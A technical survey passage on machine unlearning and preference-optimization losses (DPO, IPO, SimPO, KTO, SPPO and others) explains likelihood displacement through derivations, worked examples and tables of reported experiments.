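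To look for side effects, Scholten and colleagues took tokens that occur in TOFU's forget set and measured their probabilities in unrelated Wikipedia text. Forgetting that someone is a carpenter, for instance, should not make the word "carpenter" less likely elsewhere. Compared with a model that never saw the forget set, NPO lowered these probabilities by 0.12 on average, and some fell from nearly 1 to 0. With the filtered answers, the changes were small and centred on zero. NPO can therefore damage predictions in text that shares words with the forget set, even if the text is about a different topic.

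This supports the view that the negative gradient causes the out-of-context damage. However, the method's outputs included invented facts and gibberish, and general performance dropped considerably during training before it recovered. Scholten and colleagues report that the method balances forgetting and utility better than gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, but they measured this with the same kind of word overlap that the reward uses, which favours their method.

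Removing the negative term doesn't guarantee forgetting either. Scholten and colleagues also tested SFT on the fixed reply "I don't know". The model leaked little in ordinary sampling but much more when they made its answer begin with "The answer is:". Training had changed how the model began its answer, but it could still give the information after a different beginning.

*ReLearn* replaces the targeted answers with vague but relevant ones written by another language model. On KnowUnDo, it forgot 88% of the targeted answers and kept 74% of the others, while NPO with a retain loss forgot 99% and kept 45%. ReLearn's answers also remained fluent. However, Xu and colleagues gave their method general-purpose questions and two retention terms, whereas each baseline had one retention term, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of removing the negative gradient.

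Training on random labels gives the clearest evidence that the negative term isn't solely to blame. This method raises the probability of arbitrary classes and has no explicit negative term, yet Dolgova and Stich's theory predicts the same concentration of damage. In their couch experiment, accuracy on the retained couch pictures was 66.6% with gradient ascent, 88.2% with random labels and 99.7% for the retrained model. They attribute the damage to target mismatch, where training pushes the model toward predictions on the forget set that a retrained model wouldn't make. Accuracy rose to 97.4% when they replaced the random labels with predictions from a small model trained on similar retained pictures.

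A negative gradient is therefore one way to create such a mismatch, and it is especially damaging if nothing limits it. Shared representations then spread the error, whether training lowered the probability of the right answer or raised the probability of a wrong one.

### Where the analogy with displacement holds

Moving probability to an answer with the same meaning is benign in DPO, but in unlearning it leaves the unwanted fact in place. Moving it to an unrelated answer would often be catastrophic in DPO, but in unlearning it at least removes the fact. The squeezing effect can therefore be the mechanism in both settings, even though the desirable outcome is reversed.

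Spurious unlearning also counts as displacement if a sensible substitute for the preferred response, such as an admission of ignorance, loses probability. Li and colleagues tracked answers that were likely under the original model. They found that paraphrases gained probability, but did not establish whether admissions of ignorance lost any.

Damage to retained answers resembles likelihood displacement more closely when the loss includes a retain term, as in Fan and colleagues' NPO runs, because gradient ascent alone has no term that favours those answers. Displacement compares a response's probability before and after training, whereas collateral forgetting compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. If unlearning and retraining lowered a retained answer's probability equally, the fall could count as displacement but would not be collateral forgetting.

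## IPO and other losses on the plain margin

DPO pairs each downward push with an upward push on a preferred response, which NPO lacks, but its loss only compares the two log-probabilities with each other. Several other preference losses have the same structure. For each pair, they compute

$$\ell\left(\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\right)$$

where the function $\ell$ may also contain fixed numbers, such as the reference model's log-probabilities. Adding the same constant to both log-probabilities leaves their difference unchanged, so it leaves the loss unchanged too. Such a loss determines how far apart the two log-probabilities should be, but not how high either of them is.

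The table lists five losses that Razin and colleagues place in this family. $M$ is the margin measured against the reference model, $d$ is the same margin without the reference model, and $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two responses' scores from a reward model. The third column gives the weight on $g^+-g^-$ in a training step.

| Loss | Formula for one pair | Weight on $g^+-g^-$ | Where the push ends |
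|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta M)$ | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)$ | Never |
| IPO | $\left(M-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ | $2\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}-M\right)$ | $M=\frac{1}{2\beta}$ |
| SLiC, ranking part | $\max(0,\ \delta-d)$ | 1 if $d<\delta$, otherwise 0 | $d=\delta$ |
| REBEL | $\left(\frac{M}{\eta}-\Delta r\right)^2$ | $\frac{2}{\eta}\left(\Delta r-\frac{M}{\eta}\right)$ | $M=\eta\,\Delta r$ |
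| GPO | $f(\beta M)$ | $-\beta f'(\beta M)$ | Depends on $f$ |

With a single pair and very small gradient steps, all of these losses move the parameters along the same path and differ only in speed and stopping point. If the preferred response loses probability early on that path under DPO, it also does so under IPO. Razin and colleagues' theorems therefore cover any smooth convex loss that is decreasing at the starting margin. On a full dataset, the losses weight the pairs differently, so their paths diverge.

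The level is undetermined only because a prompt has other possible responses. If the loss fixed the difference for every pair of possible responses, it would determine all their probabilities, because they must sum to one. But a preference dataset often has just one pair per prompt, so probability can move from both responses to text outside the pair.

### IPO's finite target

Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Azar and colleagues proposed IPO in 2023 because DPO can learn under-regularized models that end up giving a single response with certainty. IPO's loss is

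$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(M_\theta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the target margin is 5 nats (units of natural log-probability). Suppose the reference model gives both responses a log-probability of −80. A model that gives the preferred response −75 and the dispreferred one −80 has zero loss. So does a model that gives them −180 and −185, although the preferred response is then about $10^{43}$ times less probable than under the reference model.

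At the same margin, DPO's gradient still has a weight $\sigma(-\beta M)$ of about 0.38. IPO therefore limits how far training increases the margin, but not how far the likelihoods of both responses can fall.

Sources disagree on how much this limit achieves. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* concludes that the quadratic loss ensures regularization toward the reference model, because it discourages large changes in the ratio between two responses' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls this ratio without keeping each probability near its reference value. The objection is correct for a dataset with one pair per prompt, though the first paper's claim would hold if the data covered every possible pair of responses.

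A finite target can still reduce displacement indirectly by ending the push sooner. How much it helps depends on how far the preferred response falls for each nat of margin gained. Under gradient entanglement, the preferred log-probability changes, per nat of margin, by

$$\frac{\|g^+\|^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle}{\|g^+-g^-\|^2}$$

In the earlier example, with squared gradient norms of 1 and 4 and an inner product of 1.5, the preferred log-probability changes by −0.25 nats per nat of margin. If that rate stayed constant, the preferred response would lose 1.25 nats by the time the margin reached the target of 5. If the gradients are almost the same, with squared norms of 1 and 1.21 and an inner product of 1.09, the rate is −3. Reaching the same target at that rate lowers the preferred log-probability by 15 nats and the dispreferred one by 20. IPO's loss is then zero, but the preferred response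 has become about three million times less probable.

The target margin is also the same for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that this strengthens the training signal for pairs whose true reward difference is small and weakens it for pairs whose difference is large. A model can also reach the target and still rank a pair wrongly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) explains that IPO's target for the log-ratio between the two responses is the reference model's log-ratio plus a constant. If the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −90 and the dispreferred one −80, a model that reaches a target margin of 5 still scores the preferred response 5 nats lower.

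IPO can also lower a preferred response's likelihood directly, because its weight, unlike DPO's, can change sign. This happens if updates from other pairs push a pair's margin past its target. Entanglement aside, the next step on that pair then lowers the preferred response's likelihood and raises the dispreferred one's.

### SLiC, REBEL and GPO

SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses a hinge loss for ranking. The loss pushes with constant strength until the preferred log-probability exceeds the dispreferred one by $\delta$, then stops. A pair that already meets this target at the start gets no push. With $\delta=5$, the log-probability pairs (−75, −80) and (−180, −185) both have zero ranking loss. Unlike IPO, the hinge doesn't pull a pair back if its margin exceeds $\delta$.

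The complete SLiC method does more to preserve likelihoods than its ranking loss alone. *SLiC-HF* (2023), which applies SLiC to human preferences, adds a cross-entropy term, the same loss as in SFT, on a target response. *3D-Properties* (2024) analyses a version in which that target is the preferred response. Once the margin reaches $\delta$, the ranking loss stops lowering the dispreferred response's likelihood, and the cross-entropy term continues to raise the preferred response's likelihood. If this term has weight $\lambda$, the total loss is $105\lambda$ higher for the solution at −180 than for the one at −75. A different target response would protect the preferred one only through shared parameters. Results for the complete method therefore don't isolate the effect of the ranking loss.

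Some papers also use the name SLiC for a hinge on the margin against the reference model. *Cal-DPO* (2024) writes it as $\max(0,1-\beta M)$, which reaches zero at a margin of 10 nats when $\beta=0.1$. The paper adds a term that calibrates the reward implied by each response's likelihood, and notes that this term also works with IPO and SLiC.

*REBEL* (2024) gives each pair its own target by training the margin, divided by a constant $\eta$, to match the difference between the two responses' rewards. With $\eta=10$, a reward difference of 0.5 gives a target of 5 nats, and a difference of 0.05 gives a target of 0.5. Two almost equally good responses therefore need little separation, whereas IPO would still push them 5 nats apart. This may reduce displacement on similar pairs, but the loss remains the same if both log-probabilities fall by the same amount. REBEL also collects new data between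 rounds of training, so comparing it with offline DPO would vary the source of the responses as well as the loss.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO, IPO and the reference-based hinge as cases of one family, GPO, in which $f$ can be any of a broad class of convex functions. It shows that the shape of $f$ determines how an offline loss regularizes the model, and that this regularization differs from the penalty in RLHF. No choice of $f$ can set the level of the two log-probabilities, because $f$ takes only the margin as input.

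### Measured falls under IPO

Razin and colleagues repeated their single-prompt experiment with IPO. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps of a run, averaged over runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.88 → 0.01 |
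| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.07 → 0.06 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.62 → 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.99 → 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.91 → 0.66 |

IPO's falls were mostly smaller, but Razin and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for IPO, so its models may have changed less over the same 100 steps. They lowered the rate because training was unstable at higher rates. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that this instability may arise because IPO's squared loss depends on the reference log-ratio and the target margin, both of which can be arbitrarily large.

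Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" again moved probability to the opposite answer, "Yes". After 5 steps of IPO, "No" had gained 0.13 on average. By step 25, "Yes" had gained 0.50 and was among the three tokens that gained most in all ten runs. By step 100, " no" with a leading space had gained 0.94 and " No" with a leading space 0.06, which left almost nothing for the trained token. DPO followed much the same sequence, but "Yes" rose sooner.

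In the other five settings, the preferred token was among the three largest gainers at step 100 in every stable run, with average gains between 0.48 and 0.91. Its probability fell partway through training but, on average, ended above its starting value. By the start-to-end definition, IPO therefore caused displacement in one of the six settings.

Razin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 for IPO, which implies a target of 50 nats. Lower values of $\beta$ gave similar results, while higher values left the log-probabilities almost unchanged. The experiments therefore show that displacement can occur under a squared loss with a distant target, but they provide little evidence about targets near 5 nats.

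The safety experiment is a closer comparison because DPO and IPO used the same learning rates. It used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. The table gives the average change in the preferred responses' log-probability over three runs.

| Training | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, IPO | Llama, DPO | Llama, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own responses | −59 | −73 | −48 | −66 |
| Same data with an SFT term | +20 | +10 | +29 | +20 |
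| 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores | −46 | −46 | −28 | −29 |
| Human-labelled refusals over non-refusals | +55 | +27 | +25 | +26 |

On the models' own responses, the average fall was larger under IPO than under DPO, though the runs varied too much to establish a real difference for Llama. Both IPO falls also exceeded the 50-nat target, but this doesn't conflict with the target, which limits only the gap between the two responses.

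Changing the data changed whether the preferred response gained or lost probability, but switching between DPO and IPO did not. Under both losses, the preferred response gained probability when it was a refusal and the dispreferred one was not. The CHES score also predicted how much the preferred response's probability fell under IPO on AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset. This fits the view that similarity between the two responses drives displacement across this family of losses.

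A fall in the log-probability of preferred responses is a poor measure of harm on its own. On the filtered data, DPO lowered it by 46 and 28 nats, yet the models refused more unsafe prompts than before training. Razin and colleagues report that IPO, like DPO, can reduce refusals on the full data, and that filtering also mitigates this for IPO.

*ACPO* later found that IPO hardly changed either response's probability relative to the reference model, in the same image-and-text models that showed a late decline under DPO. It attributes this to IPO's conservative regularization, which matches what Razin and colleagues saw at higher values of $\beta$. But a model that hardly changes has little opportunity for displacement, so testing whether IPO prevents it would require comparing IPO and DPO models that had reached similar margins.

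### Summed and averaged log-probabilities

Published IPO curves may also come from different losses. The formula above uses the log-probability of the whole response, summed over tokens, but some common training software divides each sum by the number of tokens before computing IPO's squared error.

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens changes the target. With $\beta=0.1$, the target becomes a difference of 5 nats per token. For two responses of 100 tokens each, that is a difference of 500 nats between the sums, a hundred times the original target. If the responses differ in length, averaging also changes the balance between the two gradients. Subtracting 100 from both total log-probabilities leaves the plain margin unchanged, but it lowers the average by 2 for a 50-token response and by only 1 for a 100-token response, so the averaged loss is no longer a function of the plain margin.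 Comparing IPO results therefore requires checking the implementation as well as the value of $\beta$.

### Replacing the KL penalty

Pipano and colleagues change the penalty from which DPO is derived. In RLHF, this penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It belongs to a larger class, the f-divergences. Let $r(y)$ be a response's probability relative to the reference model. An f-divergence is then

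$$D_f=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f(r(y)),\qquad f(1)=0$$

The KL penalty uses $f(t)=t\log t$. Repeating DPO's derivation with another function gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_f=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta f'(r(y^+))-\beta f'(r(y^-))\right)\right]$$

For the KL penalty, $f'(t)=\log t+1$, and the ones cancel, which leaves the DPO loss. Other choices of $f$ generally give losses that depend on more than the plain margin.

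The derivation works only for functions $f$ whose optimal model gives every response a positive probability, because otherwise the reward difference cannot be expressed through the model's probabilities. For smooth functions whose slope has a limit at zero, Pipano and colleagues prove that the derivation works exactly when this slope goes to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero. Earlier work also required $f$ to be convex, which they show is unnecessary.

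Their condition for resisting displacement concerns where $f$ has its minimum. It generalizes the earlier result for DPO, where a penalty on only the dataset's responses gives the same loss but limits those responses to 37% of their reference probability. For any $f$ that permits the derivation and has its only minimum at $c \le 1$, the limit is $c$ times the reference probability, under the same assumption about rewards.

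This happens because $f$ can be negative. With $f(t)=t\log t$, a response at its reference probability adds nothing to the penalty, while one at 37% of its reference probability reduces the total. When some responses lose probability, others must gain it. A penalty over all responses includes those gains, so the total cannot fall below zero. A partial penalty leaves them out, so lowering the probability of the dataset's responses can reduce the penalty.

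For χPO, an earlier method that adds a second term to the KL penalty, the limit is 0.57. To avoid forcing a fall, $f$ must have its minimum at 1 or above. Pipano and colleagues call such a function displacement-resistant, and prove that the condition is necessary but not that it is sufficient. If the minimum is at 1, the theorem implies only that the dataset's responses end at or below their reference probabilities, which does not rule out a fall.

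SquaredPO, their proposed loss, uses $f(t)=\frac12(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SquaredPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\log r(y^+)}{r(y^+)}-\beta\,\frac{\log r(y^-)}{r(y^-)}\right)\right]$$

SquaredPO differs from DPO in dividing $\beta$ by each response's probability ratio. Pipano and colleagues suggest, as intuition rather than proof, that this strengthens the regularization on a preferred response as its probability falls.

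The formula doesn't penalize every case in which both responses lose probability. If the ratios are 2 for the preferred response and 1 for the dispreferred one, the difference inside the sigmoid is $0.35\beta$. If they are 0.5 and 0.25, the DPO margin is the same but the difference is $4.16\beta$, so SquaredPO's loss is lower even though both responses have lost probability. The protection more likely comes from the push ending early. With $\beta=0.01$ and the preferred response at its reference probability, SquaredPO's push has almost vanished once the dispreferred log-probability has fallen by 6, while DPO's weight at that margin is still 0.49.

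Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four passes with $\beta=0.01$. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing probability in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. With a smaller model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6% under DPO and 1.6% under SquaredPO.

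GPT-4 also compared summaries from the trained Llama models with those from the original model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won.

| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline, but its summaries were hardly better than the original model's. After one pass, its scores on two general benchmarks were also almost the same as DPO's. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so tuning might improve its results. The experiments are evidence that SquaredPO reduces displacement and damage from long training, but they do not yet show a clear gain in quality.

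## SimPO, ranking losses and unpaired losses

Losses on the plain margin weight the gradients $g^+$ and $g^-$ equally. Other preference losses change this balance, and a larger ratio of preferred to dispreferred weight, $d_w/d_l$, can make the preferred response's probability rise instead of fall.

### SimPO and response length

SimPO (simple preference optimization) removes the reference model and scores each response by its average log-probability per token. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed it because DPO compares a model with a reference that plays no part when the model writes its answers. They found that among the training pairs DPO ranked correctly by its own measure, almost half still had a higher average log-probability for the dispreferred response. The SimPO loss is

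$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(m-\gamma)\right],\qquad m=\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens and $\gamma$ is a target margin. Differentiating with respect to the two log-probabilities gives the weights

$$d_w=\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\,\sigma(\gamma-m),\qquad d_l=\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\,\sigma(\gamma-m),\qquad \frac{d_w}{d_l}=\frac{|y^-|}{|y^+|}$$

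In SimPO, the ratio of the preferred response's gradient weight to the dispreferred response's is the dispreferred length divided by the preferred length. The shorter response's gradient therefore gets more weight.

In the earlier example, the gradients had squared norms of 1 and 4 and an inner product of 1.5. The table shows the first-order changes in log-probability for different lengths, with the dispreferred weight set to 1 in each row.

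| Loss | Preferred length | Dispreferred length | Weight ratio | Preferred change | Dispreferred change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | any | any | 1 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| SimPO | 100 | 200 | 2 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| SimPO | 200 | 100 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −3.25 |

With the lengths swapped, SimPO lowers the log-probability of the preferred response more than DPO does. It also lowers it more for the same increase in margin, by 0.44 nats per nat of margin compared with 0.25 under DPO.

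The swapped case is probably less common, because longer responses tend to have larger gradients. A response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. If the token gradients all had the same size and direction, the norm of the sum would grow in proportion to length, and SimPO's weights would exactly offset the difference. If they pointed in unrelated directions, the norm would grow only with the square root of length, and SimPO would overcorrect. Yuan and colleagues likewise expect SimPO to move both responses in the intended directions more often than DPO when the data are heavily biased in length. When the two responses have equal length, SimPO steps in the same direction as DPO.

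Length normalization doesn't constrain the overall level of the two responses' average log-probabilities, because subtracting the same amount from both leaves the loss unchanged. The loss also has no term that refers to the starting model. Meng and colleagues found that their models stayed fairly close to it anyway, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models. They acknowledge that, in principle, a model could reach a low SimPO loss and still degenerate.

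### The target margin and the shape of the reward

Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the target is a difference of 0.5 nats per token, or 50 nats between two responses of 100 tokens. SimPO keeps pushing the margin up after it reaches the target, whereas IPO stops at its target. The factor $\sigma(\gamma-m)$ is still 1/2 at the target and shrinks gradually after that. Raising $\gamma$ keeps the push strong up to a larger margin.

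In the SimPO experiments, a larger $\gamma$ increased displacement, lowering the average log-likelihood of preferred responses. It also raised the share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly. As the likelihood fell, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against its own, first rose and then declined.

They also removed each part of SimPO in turn, training each version from a Mistral-7B SFT model. The full method had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.5%, compared with 15.1% for DPO. Setting $\gamma$ to zero reduced it to 16.8%. Removing length normalization reduced it to 11.9%, below DPO, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. This shows that length normalization improves the answers, but the test measured quality, not likelihood, so it doesn't show whether the improvement came from less displacement.

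Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, report that training on the SimPO loss usually drags the preferred likelihood down as the dispreferred one drops. Their method adds a parameter $\alpha$ that changes how the reward depends on probability. Let $\bar p=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$, the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. The AlphaPO reward is

$$r_\alpha(y)=\beta\,\frac{1-\bar p^{\,-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

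As $\alpha$ goes to zero, this becomes $\beta\log\bar p$, the reward in SimPO. The weight ratio follows by differentiation:

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l}=\frac{|y^-|}{|y^+|}\left(\frac{\bar p^-}{\bar p^+}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose two responses have the same length, and their mean token probabilities are 0.5 (preferred) and 0.25 (dispreferred). The last two columns give the difference between their rewards, in units of $\beta$, at these probabilities and after both have halved.

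| $\alpha$ | Weight ratio | Reward difference | After both halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0 (SimPO) | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

A negative $\alpha$ penalizes displacement because the loss rises when both responses become proportionally less likely. With a positive $\alpha$, the loss falls in the same case, but the reward difference also widens quickly, so the gradient shrinks sooner. The net effect in a training run depends on both the direction of the change in loss and how soon the gradient shrinks. Gupta and colleagues similarly find that the size of the gradient is not monotonic in $\alpha$.

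The AlphaPO paper describes controlled displacement as useful and excessive displacement as harmful. With a tuned $\alpha$, AlphaPO improved the AlpacaEval 2 results of instruction-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B by a relative 7% to 10% over SimPO and 15% to 50% over DPO. Part of the gain may come from having one more setting to tune.

### Ranked lists

Some datasets rank several responses to each prompt. RRHF, short for "rank responses to align language models with human feedback", compares average log-probabilities two at a time. For each pair in the wrong order, it adds the size of the error to the loss:

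$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{|y^-|}\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\right)$$

RRHF requires no minimum gap, so its ranking loss stops pushing on a pair once the better response has the higher average log-probability. Suppose judges rank three responses A, B and C from best to worst, and their average log-probabilities are −1.2, −0.9 and −1.5. Only A and B are in the wrong order, so the ranking loss pushes A up and B down and leaves C alone, even though C is worse than B.

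The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: a judge picks the best response from the full list, then the best of the rest, and so on. It extends the Bradley–Terry model, and DPO's derivation works for it too. If response $k$ in the ranking has score $s_k=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x)}$, the loss for $K$ responses is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_j}}$$

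With three equally scored responses, the model gives the first choice a probability of 1/3 and the second a probability of 1/2. The pushes on the scores are then

- $1-\frac13=+\frac23$ for the best response,
- $1-\frac13-\frac12=+\frac16$ for the middle one,
- $-\frac13-\frac12=-\frac56$ for the worst.

The pushes on the scores always sum to zero, because adding a constant to every score leaves each choice probability unchanged. A longer list therefore doesn't determine the overall level of the scores any more than a pair does.

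The loss can also push a middle response down. If the scores are 0, 2 and 0, the middle response is too likely for its rank, and the pushes become +0.89, −0.67 and −0.23. With four equally scored responses, the third gets a push of −1/12. A drop in a middle response's probability is therefore not necessarily displacement, and the definition extends most clearly to the top-ranked response.

The top response can still fall through shared parameters. Suppose its gradient has a squared norm of 1 and inner products of 0.8 and 1.5 with the gradients of the middle and worst responses. For equal scores, its log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

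$$\frac23\cdot1+\frac16\cdot0.8-\frac56\cdot1.5=-0.45$$

The loss slightly raises the likelihood of the middle response, which also raises the top response because the two are similar. If the loss pushed the middle response down instead, this similarity would make the top response fall further.

### KTO and SPPO score responses separately

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) needs no pairs, only responses that judges have labelled as good or bad. Write $r^+$ and $r^-$ for the probabilities of a good and a bad response relative to the reference model. KTO's loss on the two is

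$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\lambda_w\,\sigma(z_0-\beta\log r^+)+\lambda_l\,\sigma(\beta\log r^--z_0)$$

The constants $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ weight the two kinds of response. The reference point $z_0$ is $\beta$ times the average KL divergence between the current model and the reference model, and it is held constant when computing gradients.

SPPO (self-play preference optimization) gives each response a numerical target. In a simplified form with a target of $c$ nats, its loss is

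$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}}=(\log r^+-c)^2+(\log r^-+c)^2$$

This loss is zero only if the preferred log-probability has risen by $c$ and the dispreferred one has fallen by $c$, whereas a margin loss would be zero for any two changes that are $2c$ apart.

The table compares the losses on the earlier DPO example, in which two different outcomes have the same margin of 10. It uses $\beta=0.1$, $z_0=0$ and equal importance for both responses in KTO.

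| Preferred change | Dispreferred change | DPO | KTO | SPPO, $c=10$ | SPPO, $c=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 200 | 2,000,000 |
| +2 | −8 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 68 | 1,980,068 |
| −20 | −30 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 1,300 | 1,981,300 |

Unlike DPO, KTO and SPPO distinguish the displaced outcome in the last row from the intended one. But KTO's loss is lower after displacement than at the start, so training can reduce the loss while lowering the likelihood of the preferred response.

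KTO also does little to raise the likelihood of a good response once it has fallen far. Its weight on a good response is proportional to $\sigma'(\beta\log r^+-z_0)$, where $\sigma'(u)=\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$ is largest at zero and shrinks in both directions. After a fall of 50 nats, the upward push is under 3% of its initial strength. The downward push on a bad response shrinks in the same way, which limits further damage. If both responses have fallen equally, the ratio of their weights is still $\lambda_w/\lambda_l$. Developers tune these two constants for each task, so Yuan and colleagues draw no general conclusion about KTO.

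SPPO's protection depends on the size of its target. With $c=10$, displacement makes the loss much worse, but with $c=1{,}000$ it makes the loss better. Expanding the squares shows why:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}}=2c^2-2c\,(\log r^+-\log r^-)+(\log r^+)^2+(\log r^-)^2$$

When $c$ is very large, the margin term dominates until the log-probabilities have changed a lot. Such a target is also unreachable, because a response with a reference log-probability of −80 can gain at most 80 nats.

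Apart from a common factor, the weights in SPPO are $d_w=c-\log r^+$ and $d_l=c+\log r^-$. They are equal at the start, so the first step has the same direction as a DPO step. If both responses then become less likely, $d_w/d_l$ rises above 1 and the preferred response gets increasingly more weight. If the gradients from the SimPO example stayed constant, the preferred log-probability would fall by about $0.04c$ before it started to rise, which is 0.4 nats for a target of 10 and 37 nats for a target of 1,000. Real gradients change during training, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

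Yuan and colleagues reach a more favourable result for SPPO, with a weight ratio above 1 from the first step. Their derivation leaves out the reference model's log-probabilities, so it uses $\log\pi_\theta$, which is negative, in place of $\log r$, which starts at zero.

### A comparison on one dataset

Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on the TL;DR summaries with a range of these losses. The table shows how the log-probability of the preferred responses changed in Mistral 7B. The last column gives the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates that Meng and colleagues measured after training another Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback. R-DPO is DPO with a correction for differences in length, and DPOP is DPO with a penalty that applies while the preferred response is less likely than it was under the reference model.

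| Loss | Log-probability plotted | Preferred responses | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Whole response | Fell | 15.1 |
| R-DPO | Whole response | Fell | 17.4 |
| IPO | Average per token | Fell | 11.8 |
| SimPO | Average per token | Fell | 21.5 |
| SPPO | Whole response | Rose | – |
| DPOP | Whole response | Rose | – |
| CPO | Whole response | Rose | 9.8 |
| RRHF | Whole response | Rose | 11.6 |
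| SLiC-HF | Whole response | Rose | 10.9 |

The sizes of the falls under IPO and SimPO are not comparable with the others because they are per-token averages rather than totals. A drop of 0.5 in the per-token average is a total drop of 20 nats for a 40-token summary. The average and the total always move in the same direction for a single response, but they can move in opposite directions over a dataset because long responses count for more in an average of totals.

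CPO (contrastive preference optimization, which resembles DPO without a reference model), RRHF and SLiC-HF all add a term that directly raises the preferred response's likelihood, so their results are weak evidence about the contrastive part of each loss. The rise in preferred likelihood under SPPO is more informative because SPPO has no separate SFT term. Under SimPO, the likelihoods of both preferred and dispreferred responses fell, so length normalization did not prevent displacement on this dataset.

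The win rates provide no evidence that raising the preferred response's likelihood is enough to improve answers. SimPO lowered it and had the highest win rate, while CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF raised it and did worse than DPO. This comparison is only suggestive because the two sets of runs used different data, but it fits the finding that a moderate $\gamma$ in SimPO lowers likelihoods and improves answers.

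### The disentanglement band

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, put these losses into one framework. They take the weighted step $d_w\,g^+-d_l\,g^-$, which Yuan and colleagues used for margin losses, and apply it to losses that estimate probability ratios as well. One of these, DIL-BCE, has the weights

$$d_w=\sigma(-\log r^+),\qquad d_l=\sigma(\log r^-)$$

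If both log-probabilities have fallen by 5, the ratio of these weights is about 148. DIL-BCE therefore responds strongly when both responses become less likely, whereas KTO's ratio would not change.

Chen and colleagues combine the earlier conditions, for the preferred response to rise and the dispreferred one to fall, into one range for the weight ratio, which they call the disentanglement band:

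$$\rho\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|}\ \le\ \frac{d_w}{d_l}\ \le\ \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|},\qquad \rho=\frac{\langle g^+,g^-\rangle}{\|g^+\|\,\|g^-\|}>0$$

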